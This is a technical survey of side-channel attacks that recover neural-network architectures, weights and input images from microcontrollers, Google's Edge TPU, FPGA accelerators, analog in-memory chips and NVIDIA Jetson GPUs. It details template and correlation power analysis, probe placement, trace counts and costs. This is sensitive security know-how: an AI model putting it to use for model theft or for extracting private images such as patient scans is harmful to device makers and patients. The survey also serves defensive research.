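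The experiment used an STM32F303, a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4 processor. The network had seven inputs and layers of five, four and three neurons, which works out to 67 weights. The target was the first neuron's first weight, set to 1.43.

In the practice phase, the researchers recorded 50,000 power traces, 100 for each of 500 random sets of weights. They knew the weight and the input every time, so they could calculate the product and count its 1 bits. They picked five moments in the trace at which the signal depended most on this count, then made a template for each count by averaging the signal at these moments. They varied the other weights at the same time, so the templates did not depend on one particular network.

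In the attack phase, the weight was fixed and unknown. For each candidate w, they predicted the number of 1 bits in the product for every input, and calculated how probable the measured signals were according to the templates:

L(w) = Σ log p(tᵢ | HW(w · xᵢ))

Here tᵢ stands for the five measurements in trace i. The candidate with the highest total L is the best guess. The noise was two to three times as large as the effect of one extra bit, so the attacker has to add up L over many traces.

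They first tested values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.0001 and kept the six best. They then refined these in steps of 0.000001, and finally tested the exact 32-bit numbers around the best remaining value.

The attack recovered the weight bit for bit. To find out how many traces it needed, the researchers repeated it 100 times with random selections from 5,000 recordings. It succeeded in 88% of the attempts with 73 traces, 99% with 171, and all of them with 263 or more.

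Finding the last digits of the weight took surprisingly few traces. In one series, seven were enough to rank the true value above its 1,024 nearest neighbours. The attack had the most trouble ruling out a half, a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th of the true weight. Halving a floating-point number changes its exponent but not its fraction, so the predictions are almost the same, much as 3 and 6 tied in the example above. In the same series, the attack wrongly chose a 256th of the true weight until it had 446 traces.

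These few hundred traces are not comparable with the 150,000 recordings that Joud and colleagues made, because the chips and the measurements were too different. Fillo and colleagues also compiled their program to multiply in software, although the chip has a hardware unit for this, so the multiplication took many steps and the signal depended on the product at several moments.

The researchers recovered only one of the 67 weights, and it was the easiest, because the attacker chooses its input directly. They also practised on the same board they attacked and only reprogrammed it in between. Two chips of the same type differ slightly, and the researchers left testing the templates on another device to future work.

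### What a locked chip protects

Blocking readback and disabling JTAG would not have stopped any of these measurements, because the processor still has to load every weight and store every partial sum. Locking the chip does stop someone who only knows how to copy files. Other attackers need the device, a probe or a resistor, an oscilloscope and some knowledge of signal analysis.

An attacker can practise on a microcontroller by loading it with known weights. If a chip's weights were fixed at the factory, its buyer could vary the inputs but not the weights, so he could not build templates as Fillo and colleagues did, though he could still try correlation power analysis (CPA).

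## Google's Edge TPU: a commercial chip with an undocumented design

The Edge TPU is a Google chip that runs neural networks in devices outside data centres. Its owner can load any compatible model onto it, as with a microcontroller. But Google keeps the chip's instruction set secret, whereas microcontroller manufacturers usually publish theirs, so the Edge TPU is a good test of whether a secret design protects a model.

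*GPTPU* (Hsu and Tseng, 2021) describes the Edge TPU as a trimmed-down version of the TPUs in Google's data centres. It cost as little as $29 at the time, and it performs 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts. Google has sold it under the Coral brand as a USB stick, a plug-in card and part of a small computer called the Dev Board.

The chip does most of its computation in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply an input by a weight, add the product to a partial sum and pass the result on. Google has not disclosed the size of the grid, but *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (2025) cites estimates of 64 × 64 cells and a clock speed of up to 480 MHz. If each of the 4,096 cells does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the chip would perform about 3.9 trillion operations a second at 480 MHz, which is consistent with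 the advertised speed.

### From trained network to compiled file

The developer converts the trained network to TensorFlow Lite, the format that many phone apps use, and rounds its weights to 8-bit integers. Google's compiler, which anyone can download, then translates the operations that the Edge TPU supports and leaves the rest to the CPU of the host, the computer that controls the chip. For an input named model.tflite, the compiler saves the result as a new file named model_edgetpu.tflite.

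Google has not released the compiler's source code or the encoding of the compiled file, but outsiders can still learn some of the design. *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the chip keeps weights in its memory between runs and adds up partial sums. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, now offers an analysis of the silicon in its *Technical Report* (2026).

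The compiled file has to stay on the host because the Edge TPU has only about 8 MB of memory, which loses its contents without power. According to Coral's official documentation, *Edge TPU Compiler*, the system copies as many weights as possible into this memory when a model first runs. The chip fetches the rest from external memory during every run.

Hsu and Tseng worked out the file format by compiling many models with different dimensions and values and comparing the results. Each file began with a 120-byte header, whose last four bytes gave the size of the data section. The weights followed as unencrypted 8-bit integers, stored row by row. The file then listed the number of rows and columns and a scaling factor f, by which the compiler had multiplied the original weights. If f is 50 and the file contains the integer 64, the original weight was about 64/50 = 1.28.

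Hsu and Tseng wanted to use the chip for general matrix calculations, whereas a thief with a full network would also have to work out which numbers belong to which layer and remove the zeros that the compiler adds as padding. But the thief may not need to read the file, because he can copy it and run it on another Edge TPU. In that case, the undocumented format protects the model no better than the custom formats in phone apps did.

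A manufacturer can encrypt the model file on the host's disk, although Coral lists no compiler option for this. As with phone apps, an attacker who controls the host could still copy the decrypted model from memory. A product's owner who can read the host's storage or memory therefore doesn't need to physically attack the Edge TPU to get the model.

### Finding the signal

If the manufacturer has locked the host well, an attacker may have to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions instead. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used these emissions to recover the architectures of networks running on a Coral Dev Board. They assumed an attacker who has physical access to the device, chooses its inputs and can run his own models on the same equipment, but does not need to see the outputs.

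The researchers removed the board's fan and heat sink to place a probe close to the chip. A motorised table moved the probe over a grid of 10 by 10 squares while a small network ran. They ignored frequencies up to 240 MHz, which other parts of the board use, and found a strong signal at 500 MHz. They took this to be the chip's clock frequency, which Google does not publish, and left the probe over the square where the signal was strongest.

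The researchers also needed to start each recording at the right moment. They programmed a pin to signal the beginning of a run and used a pattern detector to refine the timing. They set this up through the board's command line, without administrator rights. An attacker with that much access to a real product might be able to copy the compiled file instead. An attacker without it would have to recognise the start of a run from the emissions alone.

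### Matching one layer at a time

A convolution layer moves small filters across an image. Its settings include the number and size of the filters, the distance they move at each step (the stride) and the activation function. Kurian and colleagues listed 432 combinations of settings for such layers and 5,000 for fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Two other layer types brought the total to 5,528 candidates for each layer.

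Earlier attacks often used a classifier, a program trained in advance to recognise layers or whole networks from their traces. A classifier fails on configurations absent from its training data. Training it on every configuration is impractical because a layer's emissions also depend on the layers before it. For example, a pooling layer, which combines neighbouring values, processes four times as much data after a convolution layer with 32 filters as after one with 8. Its trace therefore looks very different, even though its settings are the same. Even for networks of two layers, the classifier would have to distinguish 5,528², or about 31 million, combinations.

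TPUXtract needs no such training, because the attacker makes the comparison traces during the attack. He first records one trace of the secret network. At the beginning of this trace, the chip is still converting the input to 8-bit integers, so he discards everything before the signal first exceeds 80% of its maximum. He then builds a one-layer network for each of the 5,528 candidates, runs it on the chip and records its trace, called a template.

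The attacker slides each template along the secret network's trace, one sample at a time, and calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient at every position. The highest value identifies the layer and shows where it begins, so the attacker doesn't have to split the trace into layers beforehand. When the researchers attacked MobileNet V1, an image-recognition network, the best-matching template was for a convolution layer with eight 3×3 filters and a stride of 2.

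The length of the matching template shows where the layer ends. If more than 5,000 samples remain after that point, the attacker assumes there is another layer. He builds 5,528 two-layer networks, all starting with the layer he has identified, and looks for the best match again. In MobileNet V1, the second layer began 72 samples after the end of the first. The attacker adds layers in this way until he reaches the end of the trace.

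The effort grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A network with 28 layers requires 28 × 5,528 = 154,784 templates, each of which takes less than two seconds to make. The attack also works on networks that nobody has measured before, as long as every layer is among the candidates.

Google's secrecy about the instruction set makes little difference to the attack. An attacker can compile a layer with Google's compiler and measure the chip as it runs, without understanding how the chip executes the layer. The only extra work the researchers had to do because of the secret design was to find the clock frequency and the best position for the probe.

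### Networks with branches

In many modern networks, a layer can also receive data from a much earlier layer. An "add" layer sums two sets of values, and a "concatenate" layer joins them. Both leave a recognisable pattern in the trace, but the pattern does not show which earlier layer supplied the second input.

To find which earlier layers feed an add layer, Kurian and colleagues propose setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer after another. The add layer's signal weakens when the attacker reaches a layer that feeds it. They showed this on an example network, but an attacker can't directly edit the weights of a secret model. The attacker would have to achieve the same effect with special inputs or by causing faults in the chip, which the researchers did not try. The method does not work for concatenate layers, because joining values takes about the same activity whether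 or not they are zero.

### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 public networks for tasks such as recognising objects and estimating a person's pose. They recovered all the settings of 14 networks and between 99.4% and 99.7% of the settings of the other four, for an average of 99.91% over all 18. The table shows six of the networks and how long the attack on each would take, at the researchers' estimate of about three hours per layer.

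| Network | Layers | Settings recovered | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 100% | 3.5 days |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 99.67% | 8 days |
| MobileNet V3 | 75 | 100% | 9 days |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 99.4% | 9 days |
| Inception V3 | 95 | 100% | 12 days |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 100% | 30 days |

The attack's errors were small. It got one of MobileNet V2's 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that has 965. This mistake did not affect later layers.

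However, the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess the connections to any add or concatenate layer, and 17 of the 18 networks contain such layers. The 99.91% figure therefore doesn't show that an attacker could recover all the connections in these networks from the chip's emissions.

The published list of candidates also seems too short for some of the tests. It includes filters from 2×2 to 7×7, but ResNet-50 and MobileNet V2 rely heavily on 1×1 filters. The researchers presumably added candidates for these networks, in which case the attack may have taken longer than three hours per layer. However, an attacker could save time by trying common layers first, and could probably stop early if the first few layers matched a well-known network.

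The attack used specialised laboratory equipment, including a commercial probe station with a motorised table, a pattern detector and a high-end oscilloscope. Nate Nelson, writing for Dark Reading, values it at "many thousands of dollars". The attacker also needs a chip that can run his templates. If the product does not accept his models, he can buy a second Edge TPU. However, Kurian and colleagues describe an attack in which the secret network and the templates run on the same setup, so small differences between two devices might make the matches less reliable.

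Kurian and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to Google, and several Google employees gave them feedback. According to Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, the researchers worked with the company to find out how exposed its chips were. They do not report a fix, and they did not test the countermeasures they suggest, such as inserting dummy operations between random layers.

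### What an architecture is worth

Kurian and colleagues state in their paper that the attack does not extract weights, and they report no test of a recreated model. Some accounts of the work nevertheless made it sound as if the researchers had stolen complete models. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, claimed that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy" and quoted Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had recreated "the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate". The 99.91% is the share of architecture settings that the attack recovered correctly, and it does not measure how often a copy would give the right answer.

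A successful attack gives the thief an untrained network. To get a working model, the thief must collect suitable data and train the network, train it on the device's outputs, or find another way to recover the weights, of which ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

For many products, the architecture is worth little by itself. All 18 networks in the test were public. A company that trains MobileNet V3 to find faults in its machine parts invests mainly in the photographs and the training. A thief who learns that the company uses MobileNet V3 saves only the work of finding a suitable network, because the architecture is free to download.

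An architecture is worth more if the company designed it itself, for example by testing hundreds of variants to find one that runs fast enough on a cheap chip. A competitor who recovers the architecture can skip these experiments and train it on their own data. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker prepare further attacks, since correlation power analysis (CPA) requires it. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher interviewed by Gizmodo, called the recovery of whole architectures "significant" and thought companies with models on such devices had to assume it was possible.

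### Do the emissions reveal the weights?

To recover weights, an attacker needs a signal that depends on the numbers the chip processes, not just on the type of layer. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology found such a signal on the Edge TPU. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), they used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct images it was processing with several network architectures. If the device were a medical scanner, the attack could expose patients' images.

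Researchers first measured the chip's emissions as it processed known data, then used an image-generating neural network to turn new measurements into pictures. This is strong evidence that the emissions depend on the data, but it doesn't show that the weights are as easy to recover. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar, so the network can fill in details missing from the signal. Trained weights have much less of this regularity.

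Parallelism adds to the difficulty. If the estimates of the array's size are right, up to 4,096 multiplications contribute to the signal in each clock cycle. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) concludes from existing research that an attacker cannot effectively extract an unknown network's weights from the total power consumption or emissions of a highly parallel accelerator.

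No published attack appears to have recovered weights from the Edge TPU's emissions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of weight extraction by power analysis, reports that no attack is known to have extracted the weights of every layer of a realistic trained model from any edge device. The lack of a known attack doesn't prove that extraction is impossible, and few researchers seem to have tried it on this chip.

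Attacks on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, another commercial accelerator, suggest that memory may be the easier target. According to Kurian and colleagues' survey of earlier work, an electromagnetic attack on the stick recovered only a few of a network's weights. Those weights had just two possible values, and the attacker had to know the network's architecture. A cold boot attack, which reads what remains in memory after a restart or a loss of power, recovered weights from the same device without analysing its emissions.

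## Dedicated circuits: FPGA accelerators and analog in-memory chips

The Edge TPU's owner can't change how many multiplications the chip performs at once, which makes it hard to measure how much this parallelism protects the weights. An FPGA designer can build a circuit with one multiplier or with hundreds, and researchers have varied this number to find out where attacks on the weights begin to fail.

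### How parallel units mix their signals

A simple accelerator consists of a row of identical processing units. Each has a multiplier, an adder and a register, which stores the partial sum of one neuron. In every clock cycle, the circuit sends the same input to all the units, and each unit multiplies it by a different weight. All the registers then change at the same moment, so an attacker who measures the power supply sees only the total:

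P = a · (HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HDₙ) + noise

This is the earlier leakage model with one Hamming distance, HDᵢ, for each unit. The attacker can predict one term by guessing a weight but can't predict them all, because there are too many combinations of weights to try. Two 8-bit weights have 65,536 combinations, and eight have about 18 billion billion.

The microcontroller in the earlier example had a secret weight of 3 and received the inputs 1, 5, 7 and 10. Suppose a second unit multiplies the same inputs by 1 at the same time, and both registers start from zero.

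| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bits in the first unit (weight 3) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 bits in the second unit (weight 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total, which the attacker measures | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction for a weight of 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The prediction for 5 is exactly proportional to the total, so its correlation is 1.00, although neither unit uses that weight. The predictions for the true weights, 3 and 1, have correlations of only 0.87 and 0.82.

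More inputs would break this coincidence but wouldn't remove its cause. An attacker can average out random noise by recording more traces, but not the second unit's signal, because it depends on the same inputs as the first unit's. Encryption chips differ because their parallel parts usually process different data.

### At how many units the attack fails

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich measured this effect in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*. They first simulated a row of units with random 8-bit weights and inputs and no noise, which is the best case for an attacker. With one unit, the right weight had a correlation of 1. The correlation fell as they added units and levelled off beyond about 30. For the eighth product of each neuron, they fitted this curve, where n is the number of units:

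r(n) = 0.482 · e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

The fit is poor at the start, giving 0.68 instead of 1 for a single unit, but it shows that the correlation never approaches zero. The attack fails because wrong candidates come to correlate more strongly than the right one. This happened at about 15 units, or about ten if the attacker targeted each neuron's first product. First products are hard to tell apart for the same reason that 3 and 6 tied in the earlier example.

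The researchers then built the circuit on an Artix-7 FPGA. They ran it at only 1 MHz because at higher speeds the power consumption of consecutive clock cycles overlapped. Even with a single unit, the first product was useless for the attack because loading the next input dominated the signal. They attacked the second product instead, which meant guessing two weights together. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough, but the correct pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79, only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's, at about 0.77.

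With about eight units, the attack no longer worked, even with 100,000 traces. Weights from a network trained on handwritten digits gave similar results.

The gap between 8 and 15 units comes from noise and other activity on the real chip, so an attacker with more traces or better equipment might close some of it. Above 15 units, the attack failed even without noise, so more traces would not help an attacker who guesses one unit's weights at a time.

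### An encrypted accelerator from AMD

AMD supplies a ready-made accelerator for its Xilinx FPGAs, called the DPU, as an encrypted design that customers can put on their chips but can't read. The encryption protects AMD's circuit and doesn't directly protect the customer's model. However, it also hides information that an attacker needs for correlation power analysis (CPA), such as which weights the circuit uses in each clock cycle and which values its registers hold.

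In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) used side channels to work out the internals of the DPU and then attacked the models running on it. Their work challenged the assumption that such accelerators are too complex, and their signals too weak, for side-channel attacks.

According to the Munich researchers, Gongye and colleagues recovered the architecture of an unknown network from electromagnetic traces. They also recovered weights in the first two layers, but only from filters with one input channel and one output channel, and only when they set all inputs except one to zero.

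A channel is one set of values for the whole image, such as its red values. A filter for colour images has separate weights for red, green and blue, and a parallel accelerator can multiply several of them in the same cycle. If an input is zero, its product is zero whatever the weight is, so the attacker can eliminate unwanted products by setting their inputs to zero. This doesn't separate the products of several output channels computed in parallel, because each output channel has its own filter, and all the filters multiply the same remaining input.

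Most networks for photographs do not meet these conditions. The first layer of ResNet-50, for example, has three input channels and 64 output channels. Gongye and colleagues noted that even a filter with two channels is harder to attack. The attacker also can't directly set the inputs of deeper layers to zero.

An online summary of the conference talk by Gongye and colleagues claims "full model parameter recovery", but *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* calls the weight recovery a "simplified corner case". The paper's account is more credible because it explains how the experiment worked. Encrypting the design did not keep the accelerator's internals or the network's architecture secret. Parallelism was the main obstacle to recovering the weights.

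### Measuring from inside the same chip

An attacker who can place a circuit on the victim's FPGA can detect changes in the victim's power use without a probe. Both circuits share the wires that supply power, so when one draws more current, the voltage drops slightly for the other.

In 2022, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues used this effect to recover weights, which they believed nobody had done before (*High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*). Their sensor was a time-to-digital converter, a long chain of logic elements through which a clock signal travels. A lower voltage slows the signal, so it passes fewer elements in a fixed time. The attacker counts these elements to measure the voltage.

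Dubey and colleagues attacked a binarized network, in which each weight is +1 or −1. Its circuit needs no multiplier because it either adds each input to the partial sum or subtracts it. They attacked three weights at a time, which gives only eight combinations, and predicted for each combination how many bits would change in the register that holds the partial sum.

The correct combination passed a 99.99% confidence threshold after 400 traces with an oscilloscope attached to the board, and after 25,000 traces with the sensor inside the chip. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the first three weights and did not report how often it succeeds when repeated. They argue that an attacker could continue through the network three weights at a time.

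Several conditions made the attack easier. The attacker knew the architecture and the inputs, and the sensor began measuring when the network started. A single unit's signal was too weak on this board, so the researchers built 256 copies of the unit under attack. The copies reinforced one another's signals, whereas the 256 units of a real accelerator would use different weights, so their signals would mix. The experiment is good evidence that a sensor inside the chip can replace an oscilloscope, but it did not test the protection that parallelism gives.

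The researchers used a laboratory board, and it is doubtful that the attack would work in today's commercial clouds, because it requires two customers to share a chip. Cloud customers have generally rented whole FPGAs, and there is little sign that large providers now put two customers on the same one. Dubey and colleagues note that Amazon rents out FPGAs and argue that providers could save money by dividing one chip among several customers, but they don't name a provider that does so.

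Renting a whole FPGA does not prevent every remote power measurement, however. Some boards that combine an FPGA with an Arm processor have built-in current sensors that software can read, so an attacker who can run a program on the board may not need his own measuring circuit.

### Finding the layout of the circuit

FINN is an open-source tool from Xilinx that turns a trained network into a circuit with a separate block for each layer. FPGAs often lack the space to give every neuron its own unit, so FINN lets the designer fold a layer so that several neurons share one unit. If a layer has 64 neurons and 16 units, each unit computes four neurons in turn, and the layer is folded four times.

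In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) describes how to recover this layout with sensors like those of Dubey and colleagues. Meyers and two colleagues trained a classifier on voltage traces from one FPGA board and tested it on a second board of the same type. The attacker knew when each run started and where one layer ended and the next began, but not the inputs.

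The classifier identified the folding correctly in 98 to 100% of cases. Although the researchers trained it at room temperature, it was still correct at least 93% of the time when they cooled the second board to 0 °C or heated it to 70 °C. Using a second board makes the test more realistic than one in which the attacker practises on the target itself.

Knowing the folding also helped to recover the number of neurons per layer. A classifier trained only on unfolded layers found the right number in 44% of cases. When the researchers first identified the folding and then used a classifier trained for it, accuracy was 100% in their example with fourfold folding. That classifier only had to choose among 16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons, so the attack might do worse on a network with an unusual number.

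A thief who wants to run the model on another device doesn't need to know the folding, but it helps him judge whether he can extract the weights, because a heavily folded layer has few units. One of the test circuits had only four units per layer, which is below the limit that the Munich researchers found. This comparison is rough because all the layers of a FINN circuit work at the same time and add to the signal, and each unit can process several inputs at once. Meyers did not recover weights in this attack and considers them much harder to extract than the architecture, especially from highly parallel FPGA accelerators.

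NVIDIA has published the full design of its NVDLA accelerator, so an attacker can look up its layout. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay implemented the smallest version on an FPGA and measured its power consumption. This version applies up to eight filters to the same input at once, and its power consumption rose with the number of active filters, so the researchers could count them. A layer with 20 filters showed up in the power trace as successive batches of eight, eight and four. Larger filters took longer, which revealed their size.

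Parallelism helps an attacker who wants to learn the model's architecture. The signals from units running in parallel add together, which hides the individual weights, but the attacker can tell from the size of the total how many units are working.

Gupta and colleagues had to remove a lot of noise first, because a Linux operating system was running on the same FPGA. They kept only frequencies between about 35 and 100 MHz. They then trained classifiers on traces from small networks and tested them on 100 traces from LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits:

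| Setting | Recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| Number of filters running in parallel | 100% |
| Filter size | 100% |
| Size of the pooling window | 99% |
| Type of pooling (average or maximum) | 95% |

The filter-size classifier only had to distinguish 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 filters. Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover weights, which they said would require a different attack. They did not test NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier products, which also use NVDLA.

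### A chip that computes inside its memory

In an analog compute-in-memory chip, the memory cells that hold the weights also take part in the multiplication. This saves energy because the chip doesn't have to move the weights to a separate arithmetic unit for each calculation. The chip also does far more calculations at once than the FPGA circuits above.

Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, describe the first power side-channel measurements on a manufactured chip of this kind. The chip has 256 rows and 32 columns of 6-bit weights. In each cycle, it multiplies single bits of the inputs by single bits of the weights and represents the results as voltages: 0 volts for −1, 0.45 for 0 and 0.9 for +1. Capacitors combine the voltages in each column, and a converter digitizes the result. The chip computes 40,960 of these products per cycle and runs at 200 million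 cycles a second.

The researchers ran the first layer of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on a brain scan. They placed a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines and recorded the current. The chip processes an 8-bit input one bit at a time, so each pixel position produces eight short segments in the trace. The researchers took the strongest signal in each segment as an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how many input bits were active, and calculated the brightness of the pixel:

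b = a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + … + 128a₇

The reconstructed scan scored 0.71 for similarity to the original, where identical images score 1. This method would have reached only 0.92 even with perfect knowledge of the active bits.

The attack works despite the parallelism because it needs only the total activity. Bright areas of a scan activate more bits than dark ones, so the attacker can draw a picture from the total. To recover a weight, the attacker would have to separate its effect from those of thousands of others, which Wilhelmstätter and colleagues did not attempt.

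Images have also leaked from FPGA accelerators. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, Meyers reports reconstructing images and sounds from single traces, with recognition rates of up to 96%. The attack worked even if the attacker had practised on a network with different weights. Like the Edge TPU image reconstruction, this does not show that the weights are exposed too.

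Like the Edge TPU, the analog chip loses its weights without power, so a product would have to store another copy of the model elsewhere. An attacker might find that copy easier to reach.

### Ways around parallelism

The limits of eight and 15 units apply to an attacker who measures the whole chip. A small electromagnetic probe held close to the silicon picks up some units more strongly than others. The Munich researchers estimated that the probe would have to isolate no more than 15 units in theory, and no more than four on their FPGA. They did not try this, and it may require opening the chip's package. Gongye and colleagues also suggested local measurements for attacking filters with more channels.

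The limits also depend on how the circuit distributes its inputs. In some systolic arrays, neighbouring cells process different inputs, so their signals behave more like random noise, which the attacker can reduce by collecting more traces. Yoshida and colleagues recovered weights from such an array in 2020 by running successive correlation analyses. Their array had only nine cells, and Gupta and colleagues object that it was tested alone rather than in a complete accelerator.

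Published FPGA attacks have therefore separated different weights working in parallel only up to around ten units. Beyond that, researchers have had to use zeros to make the other products zero or, like Dubey and colleagues, make copies of the same unit. Commercial accelerators such as the Edge TPU can have far more units. However, researchers have recovered some weights from the early layers of networks on GPUs, which also compute in parallel.

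A manufacturer who builds a large accelerator for speed automatically gets this protection. A small accelerator with only a few units, such as a battery-powered device might use, is much less protected.

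## NVIDIA GPUs: weights recovered from early layers

A GPU performs hundreds of calculations at once, far more than the 15 or so at which the simulated FPGA attack failed. Before 2023, researchers who measured GPUs had recovered only architectures. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two versions of NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer with a GPU that manufacturers build into products such as cameras, drones and robots. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

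### Why a GPU should hide its weights

A GPU splits a program into many threads, which carry out the same instructions on different numbers. It runs them in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally execute each instruction together. The warps run on blocks of circuitry called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight. Each multiprocessor can start instructions for four warps, or 128 threads, in the same clock cycle, so a probe picks up the sum of many calculations.

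The timing is uncertain too. In every clock cycle, a scheduler picks which waiting warps to run next, and its choices can differ between runs. The clock is also unstable. The multiplication that the attacker wants to measure therefore happens at a slightly different point in each trace, and comparing the traces at one fixed moment mixes it with unrelated work.

Newer NVIDIA GPUs also have tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices in a single instruction. They do even more calculations at once, and they add up several products before the GPU stores a result, so the attacker can't follow the partial sum one weight at a time. If each stored result includes four new 8-bit weights, the attacker has to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of the 256 for a single weight.

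Many threads on a GPU multiply the same weight by different parts of the image, whereas the FPGA's units multiplied the same input by different weights. The GPU threads' signals vary more independently, so an attacker with many traces can average out much of the interference.

### Understanding NVIDIA's closed software

Correlation power analysis (CPA) requires the attacker to know which partial sums the processor stores and in what order. On a Jetson, this depends on TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks. TensorRT times several ways of computing each layer and picks the fastest. NVIDIA does not publish the source code for these computations, but it supplies a tool that translates compiled GPU programs into readable machine instructions. Horvath and colleagues used this tool to work out how TensorRT computes a layer.

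Each convolution program had three parts. The first prepared 64 registers for the partial sums, the second did the multiplications, and the third added the biases and applied ReLU. The details depended on the number format.

With 16-bit floating-point weights, one instruction multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds the products to two separate partial sums. Each sum takes in only one new weight at a time, so the attacker can recover the weights one by one, as on a microcontroller.

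With 8-bit integer weights, one instruction adds four products to the same sum:

s_new = s_old + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The attacker has to guess all four weights together unless he can set three of the inputs to zero, as in the attack on AMD's accelerator. The first layer of the researchers' test network took greyscale images, so the program already left three of the four places empty.

### Finding where and when the chip leaks

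The researchers removed the heat sinks, cooled the chips with a fan and looked for the best position for an electromagnetic probe. On the Jetson Nano, they got a good signal between two capacitors in the power supply circuit and at several places on the chip's surface. On the Orin Nano, the same probe picked up nothing useful over the chip, but it worked next to some nearby capacitors.

To find out when a particular weight leaks, they used a device on which they could change the weights. They recorded one set of traces with the weight fixed and another in which it took a new random value each time, and kept everything else the same. For each moment in the traces, they then calculated Welch's t, which compares the averages of the two sets:

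t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average signals, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. For the first weight on the Jetson Nano, 30,000 traces were enough to reveal a leak near the start of the multiplications, and the bias leaked much more clearly.

Because the clock was unstable, the researchers first had to align the traces. They stretched and compressed each trace along its whole length to find the leaking moments. This weakened the signal, so for the attack they went back to the raw traces and only shifted each one until the part around the leak matched a reference.

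### Recovering the weights

The final step was the same correlation attack as on a microcontroller, using electromagnetic traces. For 16-bit weights, the researchers tested all roughly 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5.

The correlations were tiny. In examples from a conference talk by Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), also called *BarraCUDA*, the correct candidate's correlation was about 0.01 to 0.02. A correlation calculated from n traces fluctuates randomly by about 1/√n. That is 0.01 with 10,000 traces, as large as the signal, but about 0.0004 with seven million, so the correct weight can stand out.

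The targets were variants of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Weights and biases listed as recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Maximum number of traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
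| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The preprint lists these totals but shows detailed results for only a few individual weights, and it gives no success rate for a whole layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, provides an indirect estimate from a simulation of the 16-bit attack. The simulation recovered the exact values of 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second, which the paper calls consistent with the original results.

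The researchers also tested whether more threads would hide the 8-bit weights better. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images together instead of one, the first layer used 7,232 threads instead of 512. The attack then needed up to 500,000 traces, compared with an average of about 300,000 for a single image. The extra threads made little difference because a small GPU can't run them all at once, so most have to wait. But collecting and aligning the longer traces took five days.

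In another test, they attacked a single fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons. They set three of every four inputs to zero and again needed about 300,000 traces on average. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so an attacker can use the same traces for all 512.

### The cost of a complete model

EfficientNet-B0 has about five million weights. Recovering all of them on one GPU, at five minutes each, would take about 48 years. At the same rate, the 9,564 values from the Jetson Nano would take about 33 days.

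An attacker would therefore have to divide the work among many GPUs, which is possible because the filters in a layer work independently and each GPU can attack a different one. With 1,000 GPUs, the 48 years would shrink to about 17 days if no GPU ever had to wait. In practice, some would, because the attacker needs a layer's outputs before starting on the next layer. In their talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated the cost for five million weights at $50,000 to $60,000, which works out to 12 to 14 cents per GPU-hour.

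This estimate assumes that every weight is as easy to recover as those in the early layers, which is clearly too optimistic for 8-bit networks. From the second layer on, each partial sum includes four new weights at once, and the attacker can't directly set three of the inputs to zero, so he would have to test almost 17 million times as many candidates as for a single weight. The biases are also hard to recover, because TensorRT stores them as 32-bit numbers in these networks. The researchers therefore stopped after recovering the first layer's weights.

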